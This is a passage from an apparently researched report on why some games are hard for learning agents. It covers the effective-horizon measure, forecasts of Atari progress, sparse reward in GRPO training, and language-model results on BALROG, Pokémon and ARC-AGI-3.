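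Delaying rewards does not by itself increase the effective horizon. If the helpful version gave all its points at the end, GORP would do just as well, because it compares final scores. In earlier experiments, delay hurt learners partly because they discounted later rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues used discounting only in MiniGrid, so BRIDGE is a poor test of that problem. The effective horizon also does not account for partial observability.

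### How well the number predicted success

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones, which also estimate how much experience a learner needs:

- The worst-case formula assumes that the learner has to try about half of all possible action sequences.
- The *covering length* is the number of random games needed to try every action in every state.
- The *UCB* formula multiplies the numbers of states, actions and steps, and applies to learners that explore systematically.
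- The *effective planning window* is how far ahead a player must look if it ignores all later rewards.

Each cell in the table below gives the result for PPO, then DQN. Rank correlation measures how well a formula ordered the solved environments by difficulty. The typical error is the median factor by which the predicted number of steps was wrong. AUC is the chance that the formula rates a random solved environment as easier than a random unsolved one, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy is the share of environments that the best single cutoff sorts correctly into solved and unsolved.

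| Predictor | Rank correlation | Typical error | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24, 0.15 | 72 billion, 55 billion | 0.57, 0.67 | 63%, 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35, 0.27 | 6.3 million, 3.9 million | 0.78, 0.86 | 72%, 85% |
| UCB | 0.26, 0.31 | 20, 31 | 0.68, 0.67 | 67%, 77% |
| Planning window | 0.69, 0.58 | 110,000, 80,000 | 0.78, 0.88 | 75%, 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81, 0.74 | 31, 67 | 0.92, 0.92 | 86%, 86% |
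| The other algorithm's results | 0.77, 0.77 | 2.3, 2.3 | 0.84, 0.86 | 85%, 99% |

The effective horizon ranked the environments by difficulty for PPO about as well as DQN's results did, and for DQN about as well as PPO's results did, even though computing it requires training neither algorithm. It was clearly better than the older formulas at predicting outright failure for PPO, but only slightly better for DQN, where two of those formulas were almost as accurate. DQN solved 75% of the environments, so always predicting success would have been 75% accurate.

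Some individual predictions were close. The entries for Seaquest and Skiing both last ten decisions. The formula predicts 3,600 steps for Seaquest, which PPO solved in 4,000 and DQN in 1,000. It predicts 5.9 million for Skiing, which DQN solved in 3.6 million and PPO had not solved after 5 million. But the Seaquest entry ends long before the submarine could run out of air, so the comparison doesn't test the formula on that delayed danger.

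A longer version of a game can be easier to play perfectly. In Freeway, the bound on the effective horizon is 55 for the 100-step version and 30 for the 200-step version, and DQN solved only the 200-step version. But the formula greatly overestimated how much experience DQN needed, predicting 2 trillion steps instead of 2.9 million.

No one has compared the effective horizon directly with a list of features. The "easy" and "hard" labels from the 2016 taxonomy of Atari games correctly sort 34 of 46 games (74%) by whether DQN passed the 75% bar, while always predicting a pass would have been right 57% of the time. The effective horizon was right 86% of the time for PPO, against 61% for always predicting success. That is a somewhat larger improvement, 25 percentage points compared with 17. But the two results come from different games with different standards of failure, and DQN's scores were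 already known when the taxonomy was written.

### Predicting the effect of better rewards

A useful measure should also predict which changes to a task will speed up learning. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with shaped rewards for moving towards the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They calculated the effective horizon with and without the shaped rewards, then compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change.

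The effective horizon gave some indication of which reward-shaping changes would help more, but its estimates of how much they would help were far off. Its predictions had a correlation with the actual effects of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the planning window. The other formulas ignore rewards, so they predict that shaping will make no difference. That prediction was typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, while the effective horizon's predictions were typically wrong by factors of 2.4 and 12.

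This test included only environments that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping. It could not show whether the effective horizon predicts when shaping will turn a failure into a success, which is what a forecaster would most want to know.

### Games with an element of chance

GORP memorises a list of actions, so it fails if the same action can have different results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) adapted the effective horizon to games with chance events in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They added sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous move, to all 155 BRIDGE environments. In more than half, an agent could still earn at least 95% of the best possible return by always choosing the action with the highest average return if all later moves were random.

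Their algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network on random play to predict the final score from the current state and action. The network can estimate values for states absent from its training data, whereas GORP has to return to the same state repeatedly. To look further ahead, SQIRL updates these estimates k − 1 times, each time assuming the player makes the best choice at the next step. It then fixes its policy for the current step and moves to the next one.

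The effective horizon also needs a new definition, because the old one depends on GORP. If Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best after looking k moves ahead, the new version is

H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ²))

with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A smaller difference takes more random games to detect. With 10 actions, a difference of 0.1 adds 2 to the effective horizon and a difference of 0.01 adds 4.

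PPO solved 96 of the sticky environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL did about as well as PPO and DQN, beating both on three and losing to both on two.

This supports the explanation that deep reinforcement learning often works because random play contains enough information. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the results, because Laidlaw and colleagues had to run SQIRL repeatedly to find out whether it could succeed. For each sticky environment, they tried five values of k and searched for the smallest m that worked.

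### Using it to make a forecast

For the largest BRIDGE tables, calculating the effective horizon takes longer than training the agent and seeing whether it fails. Building and analysing a table took from under a minute to about five days, with up to 128 processor threads and 500 gigabytes of memory, while a full training run of PPO or DQN took between two and eight hours. A full-length Atari game is far too large to tabulate.

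A forecaster could instead run GORP, which needs only the ability to play the game. In deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two and at least one of them on three more. But this approach tests one learner to predict another, and it predicted less well than the calculated number. When Laidlaw and colleagues used GORP's results to predict which BRIDGE environments PPO would solve, the AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the calculated number.

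The effective horizon also doesn't account for *generalisation*, a learner's ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states. In a 15-second version of Pong, the formula predicts about 5 billion steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 150,000. They probably learned how to hit the ball and reused that skill in later rallies, whereas GORP has to solve each step separately.

The reported accuracy is probably also somewhat too high. The team noticed the random-play pattern in BRIDGE, developed the measure from it, and tested the measure on the same environments. They also chose the cutoff that gave the best accuracy on those environments.

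Results on other games have been less encouraging. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained DQN on grid worlds and adjustable versions of Freeway and Breakout. They tried to predict its cumulative shortfall in reward from the effective horizon, two other measures of difficulty, the type of game and how the game appeared to the agent. Together these explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models explained 60% for agents that received the state as a list of numbers and 30% for agents that received images.

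In a four-by-four grid with holes to avoid, DQN scored 0.98 out of 1 when it received the state as numbers and 0 when it received a picture. Both versions had the same states, actions and rewards, and therefore the same effective horizon. No measure calculated from the game's table alone could have predicted the difference. The study doesn't refute the BRIDGE results, because it measured losses throughout training rather than eventual success and assumed a simple linear relationship.

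Other measures based on random behaviour have got even simpler comparisons wrong. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) measures how much an untrained network's score depends on its random weights, on the theory that a task is easier if the weights matter more. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, found that this measure rated a two-joint robot arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm, and that a related measure rated sparse rewards as easier than dense ones. The paper did not test the effective horizon, which evaluates actions by random play but doesn't use random networks.

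### Difficulty depends on the starting policy

GORP can finish its trial games with any policy, not just random play, and the effective horizon depends on that policy. In the misleading game above, suppose the player goes left 90% of the time. Looking one move ahead, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is more than the 0.75 for going right. The effective horizon of the same game therefore falls from 3 to 1.

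Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 BRIDGE environments by changing PPO's starting policy. For Atari, they used a policy trained to imitate human players, and for Procgen, one trained on 500 other levels. They report that the effective horizon, recalculated with these policies, accurately predicted how much PPO's learning time would change. Three of the four older formulas don't include the starting policy, and the fourth, the covering length, gave very inaccurate predictions.

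A bad starting policy can make a task harder than random play does. If the policy almost never takes a necessary action, the trial games will rarely show what that action is worth. The team guarded against this by rewarding the imitation policies for keeping some randomness.

A forecast based on random play could therefore greatly underestimate an agent that starts with relevant knowledge, such as one built on a pretrained language model. But a good starting policy helps less as the game gets longer. If the player goes left 90% of the time in a 20-move version of the misleading game, the correct first move is worth only 0.9^19, or 0.14. The player would have to go left about 98.5% of the time for that move to be worth more than the immediate 0.75.

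## Did knowing the hard features help anyone forecast progress on Atari?

Most explanations of the Atari failures came after the scores were known, but a few people published forecasts beforehand. Some extrapolated average scores, and others estimated when agents would beat people at the games that were still hard.

### A trend line and one hard game

Miles Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored the predictions about AI that he had published a year earlier. Brundage, who studies AI policy, had made five predictions about Atari for the end of 2017:

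| Forecast | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True |
| Best median score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| An agent matches A3C's score with 5% of its data | 70% | True |
| An agent scores over 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |

The scores are human-normalised, and the medians and means cover the benchmark's 49 to 57 games. Brundage forecast them by drawing a straight line and an exponential curve through the best published results and extending both by a year, which requires no knowledge of any game.

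The median forecasts came true because of Ape-X, a DeepMind system with a median score of 434%. The best comparable result from an agent that used about as much computing power as earlier ones was 223%, from *Rainbow* (2017). Ape-X kept DQN's basic approach but collected experience much faster. In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), 360 copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a single learner, which processes a billion frames in five or six hours. That is five times as many frames as DQN used in its whole training.

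Brundage asked Marc Bellemare, who had helped create both the Atari benchmark and the taxonomy of hard games, to check the results. Bellemare agreed that the forecasts had come true as written, but thought that all three forecasts of average scores would have failed if only agents with similar computing power counted. Much of the rise in scores came from extra hardware, which the trend line had not predicted.

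The accuracy of an earlier forecast also depended on which results were counted. In May 2016, Brundage predicted a median score of 190% to 250% by the end of that year, and he later judged this about right. But the result near the top of that range came from an agent with settings tuned for each game. The best median score with the same settings on every game, the standard he used for 2017, was only about 150%.

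The forecast for Montezuma's Revenge was different because it concerned a single game known to be hard. Brundage knew this but pointed out that some scores were already near 75% of the tester's. DQN with the 2016 exploration bonus had averaged nearly 80%, and one run had reached about 150%. No agent reliably passed 120% in 2017. Brundage did not count the one good run because other runs of the same method did much worse, and he blamed the mistaken forecast partly on trusting a few experts who were optimistic about AI.

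The forecast was wrong by only about a year, since random network distillation averaged more than 180% of the tester's score in 2018. Knowing that the game was hard to explore was a good reason to doubt a 2017 date, but forecasters could not tell from that whether the wait would be one year or ten.

A forecast of the median score could be accurate even if the hard games stayed unsolved. With 57 games, the median is the 29th-best score, so it can rise even if the Pitfall! score stays at zero. Badia and colleagues instead compared agents by their 5th-percentile score, which reflects only the few worst games. MuZero had the highest median of the four agents compared, but its 5th-percentile score was 0.03%, against 117% for Agent57. The 5th-percentile scores changed very little between 2012 and 2019, while average scores rose steadily.

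### Scoring the forecasts

Brundage summarised the results with a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

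Brundage's score for the whole list, which also covered speech recognition, Go and StarCraft, was 0.22. He called this slightly better than chance. His calculation has 12 terms, including one for a conditional forecast that he had decided not to count. Without it, the score is 0.21.

Whether Ape-X counts makes a much larger difference. Bellemare thought the three forecasts of average Atari scores would have failed with equal computing power. If they had, the overall forecasting score would have been 0.30, worse than saying 50% every time. As Brundage resolved them, those three forecasts average 0.12, while the one for Montezuma's Revenge scores 0.49. But the three depend on similar trends, and two of them predict the same quantity, so they provide less evidence than three independent successes would.

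The data forecast was also hard to resolve. Rainbow passed A3C's final score after about 10 million frames, but no paper clearly stated how many frames A3C used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million, which would have made the forecast narrowly false. A comparison of several papers then suggested about a billion, which made it true.

### What researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers were surveyed about when AI would be able to do various tasks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the questions and median answers. One task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The question mentioned Frostbite as a game that requires "planning to achieve sub-goals" and had caused trouble for DQN, so respondents could see an explanation of the difficulty.

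A task counted as *feasible* if a leading lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a given chance of being feasible. Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within a given number of years, and their medians were 50% for 10 years, 60% for 20 and 92.5% for 50. Both groups' medians put the chance at 50% by 2026, but the first group's reached 90% by 2031, while the second's was only 60% by 2036.

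Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 benchmark games in March 2020, less than four years after the survey. Under the survey's definition, the task may have been feasible up to a year before that. Respondents had clearly not expected it so soon, but one event happening before its 10% date doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since about one in ten such events should happen that early.

The expected date also depends on how one combines the answers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve but took the median of each of its two parameters across people. Zhang's team also surveyed researchers again in late 2019.

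| Answers and method | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 answers, median | 2026 |
| 2016 answers, averaged curves | Early 2025 |
| 2016 answers, median parameters | Late 2033 |
| 2019 answers, median parameters | 2024 |

The same answers from about 40 people give dates more than eight years apart. The 2019 respondents were still off by about four years, even though they answered only five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57. By then, the best agents had passed the human mark on all but five or six games, so the remaining games were easy to identify. The 2019 question was slightly stricter, since it asked when a lab would both achieve the task and make it public.

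### Whether Agent57 settled the question

The day after the announcement, Katja Grace, one of the survey's organisers, considered whether it resolved the forecast. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, but had several reservations:

- The testers were probably not top players, since a quick search turned up higher human scores.
- "No game-specific knowledge" was ambiguous, although Agent57 seemed to meet any likely meaning.
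- Agent57 had played 57 games, while the Atari 2600 has hundreds. Because researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of suitable games, Grace thought that success on them probably extended to the rest.
- Someone might still find a problem with the result, so it was worth waiting a few weeks.

Because the question was about testers, the doubt about them affects what the result means more than whether it counts. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow beat the human world record in only two games, so a forecast about record holders would probably have been much harder to meet.

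Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari task as achieved, but a February 2023 scoring of the survey's 32 narrow tasks counted it as not yet achieved. That scoring gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. It counted 10 of the 32 tasks as achieved, while the forecasts had implied about nine. The score would have been worse, at 0.26, if respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor.

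The scoring method treated any forecast between 10% and 50% as 10%, including the one for Atari. If the Atari task counts as achieved, its contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.81 and the overall score from 0.21 to 0.24. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so judging this one disputed event differently removes most of the apparent skill.

The question reappeared in a 2023 survey, which kept all the earlier tasks whether or not the organisers thought AI had achieved them. In that survey's wording, games like Frostbite had "initially posed problems" for DQN (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

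### Forecasting the order and forecasting the dates

The features predicted which games would be solved last better than they predicted when agents would solve them. Badia and colleagues name Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Solaris and Skiing as the four games on which earlier agents had failed most consistently. Three of them were among the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had listed in 2016 as hard to explore with sparse rewards. Four games picked at random from the 57 would include at least three from that list only about once in 220 tries.

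This is a fairer test than comparing the list with DQN's failures, which were already known in 2016. Nobody could have known then which games would stay hard for another four years. The list missed Skiing, where the main obstacle was delayed reward, which the taxonomy did not cover.

Past scores did nearly as well, though. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing were among the ten games in which DQN had barely beaten random play or had done worse than it. A forecaster who assumed that the worst games would stay the worst would also have named three of the four, with ten guesses instead of seven. The features therefore improved only slightly on past scores, although they also suggested what kind of method might help.

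Frostbite, the example in the survey, was a poor guide to which games agents would master last. The survey question took the example from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which argued that the player has to plan a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the next ice floe safely. But agents were already improving at Frostbite before the survey began. The same paper cites a later result of about 46% of human performance with a quarter of DQN's training, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) had already reported that agents began to improve sooner in Frostbite when they replayed the most informative records of past play more often. The need for sub-goals did not distinguish Frostbite from games that took years longer.

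The survey also asked when an agent would beat human novices at half the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of this at 5 years, compared with 10 years for beating testers at every game. The 2023 scoring counted neither task as achieved, but if Agent57 counts, the every-game task came first. Respondents who gave probabilities did slightly better, giving the 20-minute task a 40% chance within ten years and the every-game task 50%. Neither group had a list of features that covered both tasks, because sparse reward and delay make a game hard to learn at all, while the 20-minute limit concerns how quickly an agent learns.

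Dates are harder to forecast partly because they depend on things outside the game. Agent57 passed the human mark in Skiing through extremely long training, and MEME did so two years later with a far more efficient method. A forecaster could not have predicted from the game's features that someone would fund that much training or invent that method. Hard games also offer little trend to extrapolate. The median score across games rose a little with each general improvement, but in Pitfall!, ordinary agents stayed at or below zero for years, so a trend line would have been flat until a few new methods took the score past the human average.

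There are too few forecasts to tell much about how accurate such predictions usually are. Brundage's five come from one person in one year, and only one concerns a particular hard game. The survey has a single question about mastering all the games, which a few dozen people answered in 2016 and researchers answered again in 2019. Bellemare and colleagues did not present their taxonomy as a forecast, so it has no probabilities to score. The forecast for Montezuma's Revenge was too early and the survey's was too late, so it isn't clear whether people who know the hard features tend to expect progress too early or too late.

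## How do the same features affect language models that play games?

The Atari forecasts were mostly about programs that learn a game from its score. A language-model agent usually doesn't learn that way while it plays, so each of the four features affects it differently.

For language models, the equivalent of sparse reward is a lack of feedback on progress. DQN learned only from points, whereas a language model may already know that keys open doors. The model struggles when it misunderstands a game and nothing on the screen reveals the mistake.

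For language models, the problem of delayed danger becomes one of unrecoverable error. An Atari agent could lose thousands of lives during training and improve as it went, but a language model with a single run can't learn from its own death. Whether the game lets it undo a mistake therefore matters a great deal.

For language models, partial observability takes the form of missing context and limited memory. The model can use only what is in its prompt, and the scaffold has to drop or shorten parts of that prompt as the run gets longer. So an agent can lose track of what it learned a hundred moves ago, even if the game shows the whole board at every turn.

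Errors accumulate over long episodes. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once every 1,000 steps on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and almost no chance of getting through 30,000. This calculation applies only to mistakes the agent can't correct. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the last dungeon of Pokémon Red in about 30,000 steps, even though it certainly didn't play all of them well.

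### Training without a single success

The original problem with sparse reward survives in the way developers train language models. A common method for problems with checkable answers is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model attempts a problem G times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

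A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model also learns nothing if all 16 succeed, but in that case it has little left to learn from the problem.

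If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that the whole group fails is (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 16 fail | Average number of groups before one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 85% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 625 |

This is the corridor problem again, except that the success rate depends on what the model already knows rather than on chance. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) uses the term "exploration stagnation" because a model that trains only on its own attempts can't get past the limits it started with. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) adds that the model can still improve on these problems indirectly, since learning to solve somewhat easier ones changes the same weights.

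The problem is common on hard tasks. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set with 16 attempts per problem, so about 65% of the problems produced no success. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) measured the share of all-fail problems at successive points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 with the model's relative performance. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because a weaker model fails more problems whether or not the lost signal holds it back.

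All-fail groups can also harm the model. GRPO usually includes a second term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that when the advantages vanish, only this term still changes the weights, which can make the model drift or even get worse on hard problems.

Some of the remedies resemble those used for Atari games. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the first part of a correct solution to finish, and adjusts the length of that part until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. Salimans and Chen similarly started their agent near the key and moved the starting point back. This method made a substantial share of the all-fail problems learnable. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that use less computation by detecting and replacing uninformative groups or by predicting which problems to skip, though the model learns nothing about the problems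 it skips.

Giving credit for individual steps may not help when a model never earns a reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested two methods that estimate a step's value by continuing from it several times. If every continuation fails, the step gets no credit. For one of the methods, the researchers also tried using helper models that sometimes succeeded to continue from each step. Steps then earned credit, but the trained models still failed the hard version of the task.

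A developer can measure the success rate before training begins, which makes it a more practical predictor than a label such as "sparse reward". For example, in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026), a web agent succeeded on 11 simple browser tasks 49% of the time with its usual answers but only 32% to 38% of the time when its answers varied at random. GRPO learns from the varied attempts, which found no better solutions than the usual answers, and it did not improve the agent. The researchers then chose ten tasks on which the varied answers sometimes found a better solution, and the same training recipe raised success by 22 percentage points. Because they chose tasks where improvement seemed possible, the result does not show how much the recipe would help on other tasks.

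All-fail groups might also explain why models lag at some kinds of work. If a model fails every attempt at one kind, it can improve at that kind only indirectly, through training on others. These papers did not track whole categories of real work, so this is still a guess.

### Perception, speed and NetHack

*Atari-GPT* (2024) was an early test of general-purpose models playing Atari games by choosing the joystick moves themselves. In AtariBench two years later, specialist agents still came first on most of the games that both kinds played.

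*BALROG* (2024) tested language models on six games that researchers had built or adapted for reinforcement learning. In BabyAI, the player follows written instructions in a small grid world. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, and TextWorld is a text adventure. In Baba Is AI, the player changes the rules by pushing words around. MiniHack consists of short tasks built from NetHack, which is the sixth game. The models received no examples of good play, and the benchmark gave partial credit for progress in unfinished games.

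Models did reasonably well on the easier games, but all were very far from finishing NetHack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook that uses BALROG as an exercise, still ranks NetHack as the hardest game. It warns students not to expect a high score, whether their agent plays or they do. This advice concerns student projects, so it isn't evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

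NetHack has all four features, so its place at the bottom doesn't show which of them matters. BALROG also found an obstacle that none of the four describes. Scores fell when models received pictures of the game, although the pictures should have given them more information. The games' rules, rewards and length had not changed, so the models must have had trouble interpreting the images or using them to choose actions.

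Speed is another obstacle that isn't on the list. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang and Griffiths (2025) had models play ten popular 1990s games in real time, given only the screen and a short description of the aims and controls. The models rarely got past the opening of a game, partly because it moved on while they were still computing. The researchers therefore made a Lite version that pauses until the model replies. The best scores, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite version. Pausing the game evidently removed only a small part of the difficulty for these models, which are now old.

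### Getting stuck in Pokémon

Pokémon is a slower game in which the player walks around a large world, collects creatures, wins turn-based battles and solves puzzles in caves and buildings. ClaudePlaysPokemon, a public project run by David Hershey of Anthropic, has had successive Claude models play Pokémon Red. The model sees the screen with some added labels, such as one marking people and items, and can keep written notes. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* describes the project as the best test of the underlying model, because similar projects give their models much more help.

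Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a near-identical game, in May 2025 with one of those stronger scaffolds. No Claude model finished Pokémon Red until Opus 4.7 did in May 2026. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes where the two previous versions spent their time:

| Model | Place | Reasoning steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Silph Co., an office tower | Just over 50,000 | It overlooked or ignored a key card lying on the floor |
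| Opus 4.5 | Safari Zone | 8,000 | It searched methodically and kept good notes |
| Opus 4.5 | Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | It could not work out which switches opened which barriers |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, the last dungeon | Months, without finishing | It did not identify the floor switches that boulders have to cover |

Opus 4.5 had taken 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co. The Safari Zone had required only exhaustive search, which Opus 4.5 could do. Viewers had reasonably expected that area to be the worst obstacle, since it is large and the player is removed after a limited number of moves. Opus 4.5 also searched Silph Co. for weeks, but it had decided that items on the ground were worthless, so it dismissed the card the few times it saw it.

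The mansion was harder in a different way. Pressing a switch there changes barriers elsewhere in the building, and Opus 4.5 wrote its mistakes into its notes, which later misled it. A better memory would have preserved those mistakes too. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that in Breakout, the full transcript made Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to stall than a short selection did.

The post attributes the failure in Victory Road mainly to poor vision. A commenter who had watched the run disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking tile but took it for an item or a decoration. According to the commenter, the model once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. If the commenter is right, the model stalled because of a wrong belief and lost memory as well as weak perception, and better vision alone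 might not have ended the stall.

Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it gave up sooner on approaches that weren't working. Hershey had also added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and the model could queue more button presses in a single step. Nobody reran the older models with these changes, so no one knows how much the model contributed and how much the scaffold did. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig, a move that lets the player leave a cave at once but resets the cave's puzzles. Earlier models had used Dig when they were confused.

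Readers of the post also discussed forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus for when Claude would finish the game. The 2025 forecast was much too early, but from February 2026 the forecast was mostly for May or June. By February, forecasters knew that Opus 4.6 had reached the last dungeon, so they had one identifiable obstacle to consider.

Another weakness of Pokémon as a test is that the internet is full of guides to it. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished a later version, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone, with no maps or other aids. qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* repeated the experiment and found that the model relied on facts that were nowhere on the screen. For example, it wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game mentioned it. A model with that knowledge faces much less partial observability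 than the game's design suggests. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a game that few people have written about, as qingze did in *The Brave Wanderer* with a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 100%

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, takes this idea much further with 135 new games that share no language, symbols or story with existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game and should win, without explaining the rules or the goal. Nothing moves between turns, so slow models are not at a disadvantage.

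Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy introduction. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on a first attempt. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The foundation also used random play to measure difficulty before scoring any model. Its software mapped the states of each level, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did to calculate the effective horizon. The foundation aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leeway for introductory levels. Random play solves the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts. The benchmark therefore consists of hard-exploration games by design, with no reward before the end of a level.

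The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human reference scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The score is capped for agents that beat the human. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the total, so an agent that finishes only that level at human speed scores 6.7%. The test stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as the median person.

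At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A score of 0.5% is equivalent to finishing the introductory level at human speed in about one game in 13, and nothing else. Much simpler programs had scored higher in a 2025 preview on three hidden games. The winner scored 12.58% with a small image network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and the runner-up mapped the screens it had visited. Both explored widely in the hope of finding a solution, so the old approach to exploration was still competitive at that point.

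In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation examined 160 recorded runs from the next generation, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Other language models did the first sorting and a person checked the findings. There were three common patterns:

- The models noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint. It never put these together to reproduce the target picture.
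- They mistook the game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as Breakout.
- They won a level for the wrong reason. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing, and the model kept clicking.

The last pattern resembles the A2C agent in Invest, which learned to run to a corner because it had once received a reward after doing so. In both cases, a real reward reinforced a false explanation. The second pattern is a problem caused by prior knowledge, so DQN could not have had it.

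Scores then rose very quickly:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

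The November figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for the same model and 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, presumably with settings closer to those in the last column. In the summer, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued, and they did so with the better memory settings.

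### What the memory settings changed

A model of this kind reasons privately before it replies. The standard scaffold discards that reasoning after each turn, so the model keeps only what it wrote in its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and summarised old material when the prompt filled up. In cd82, the paint game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. With the two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

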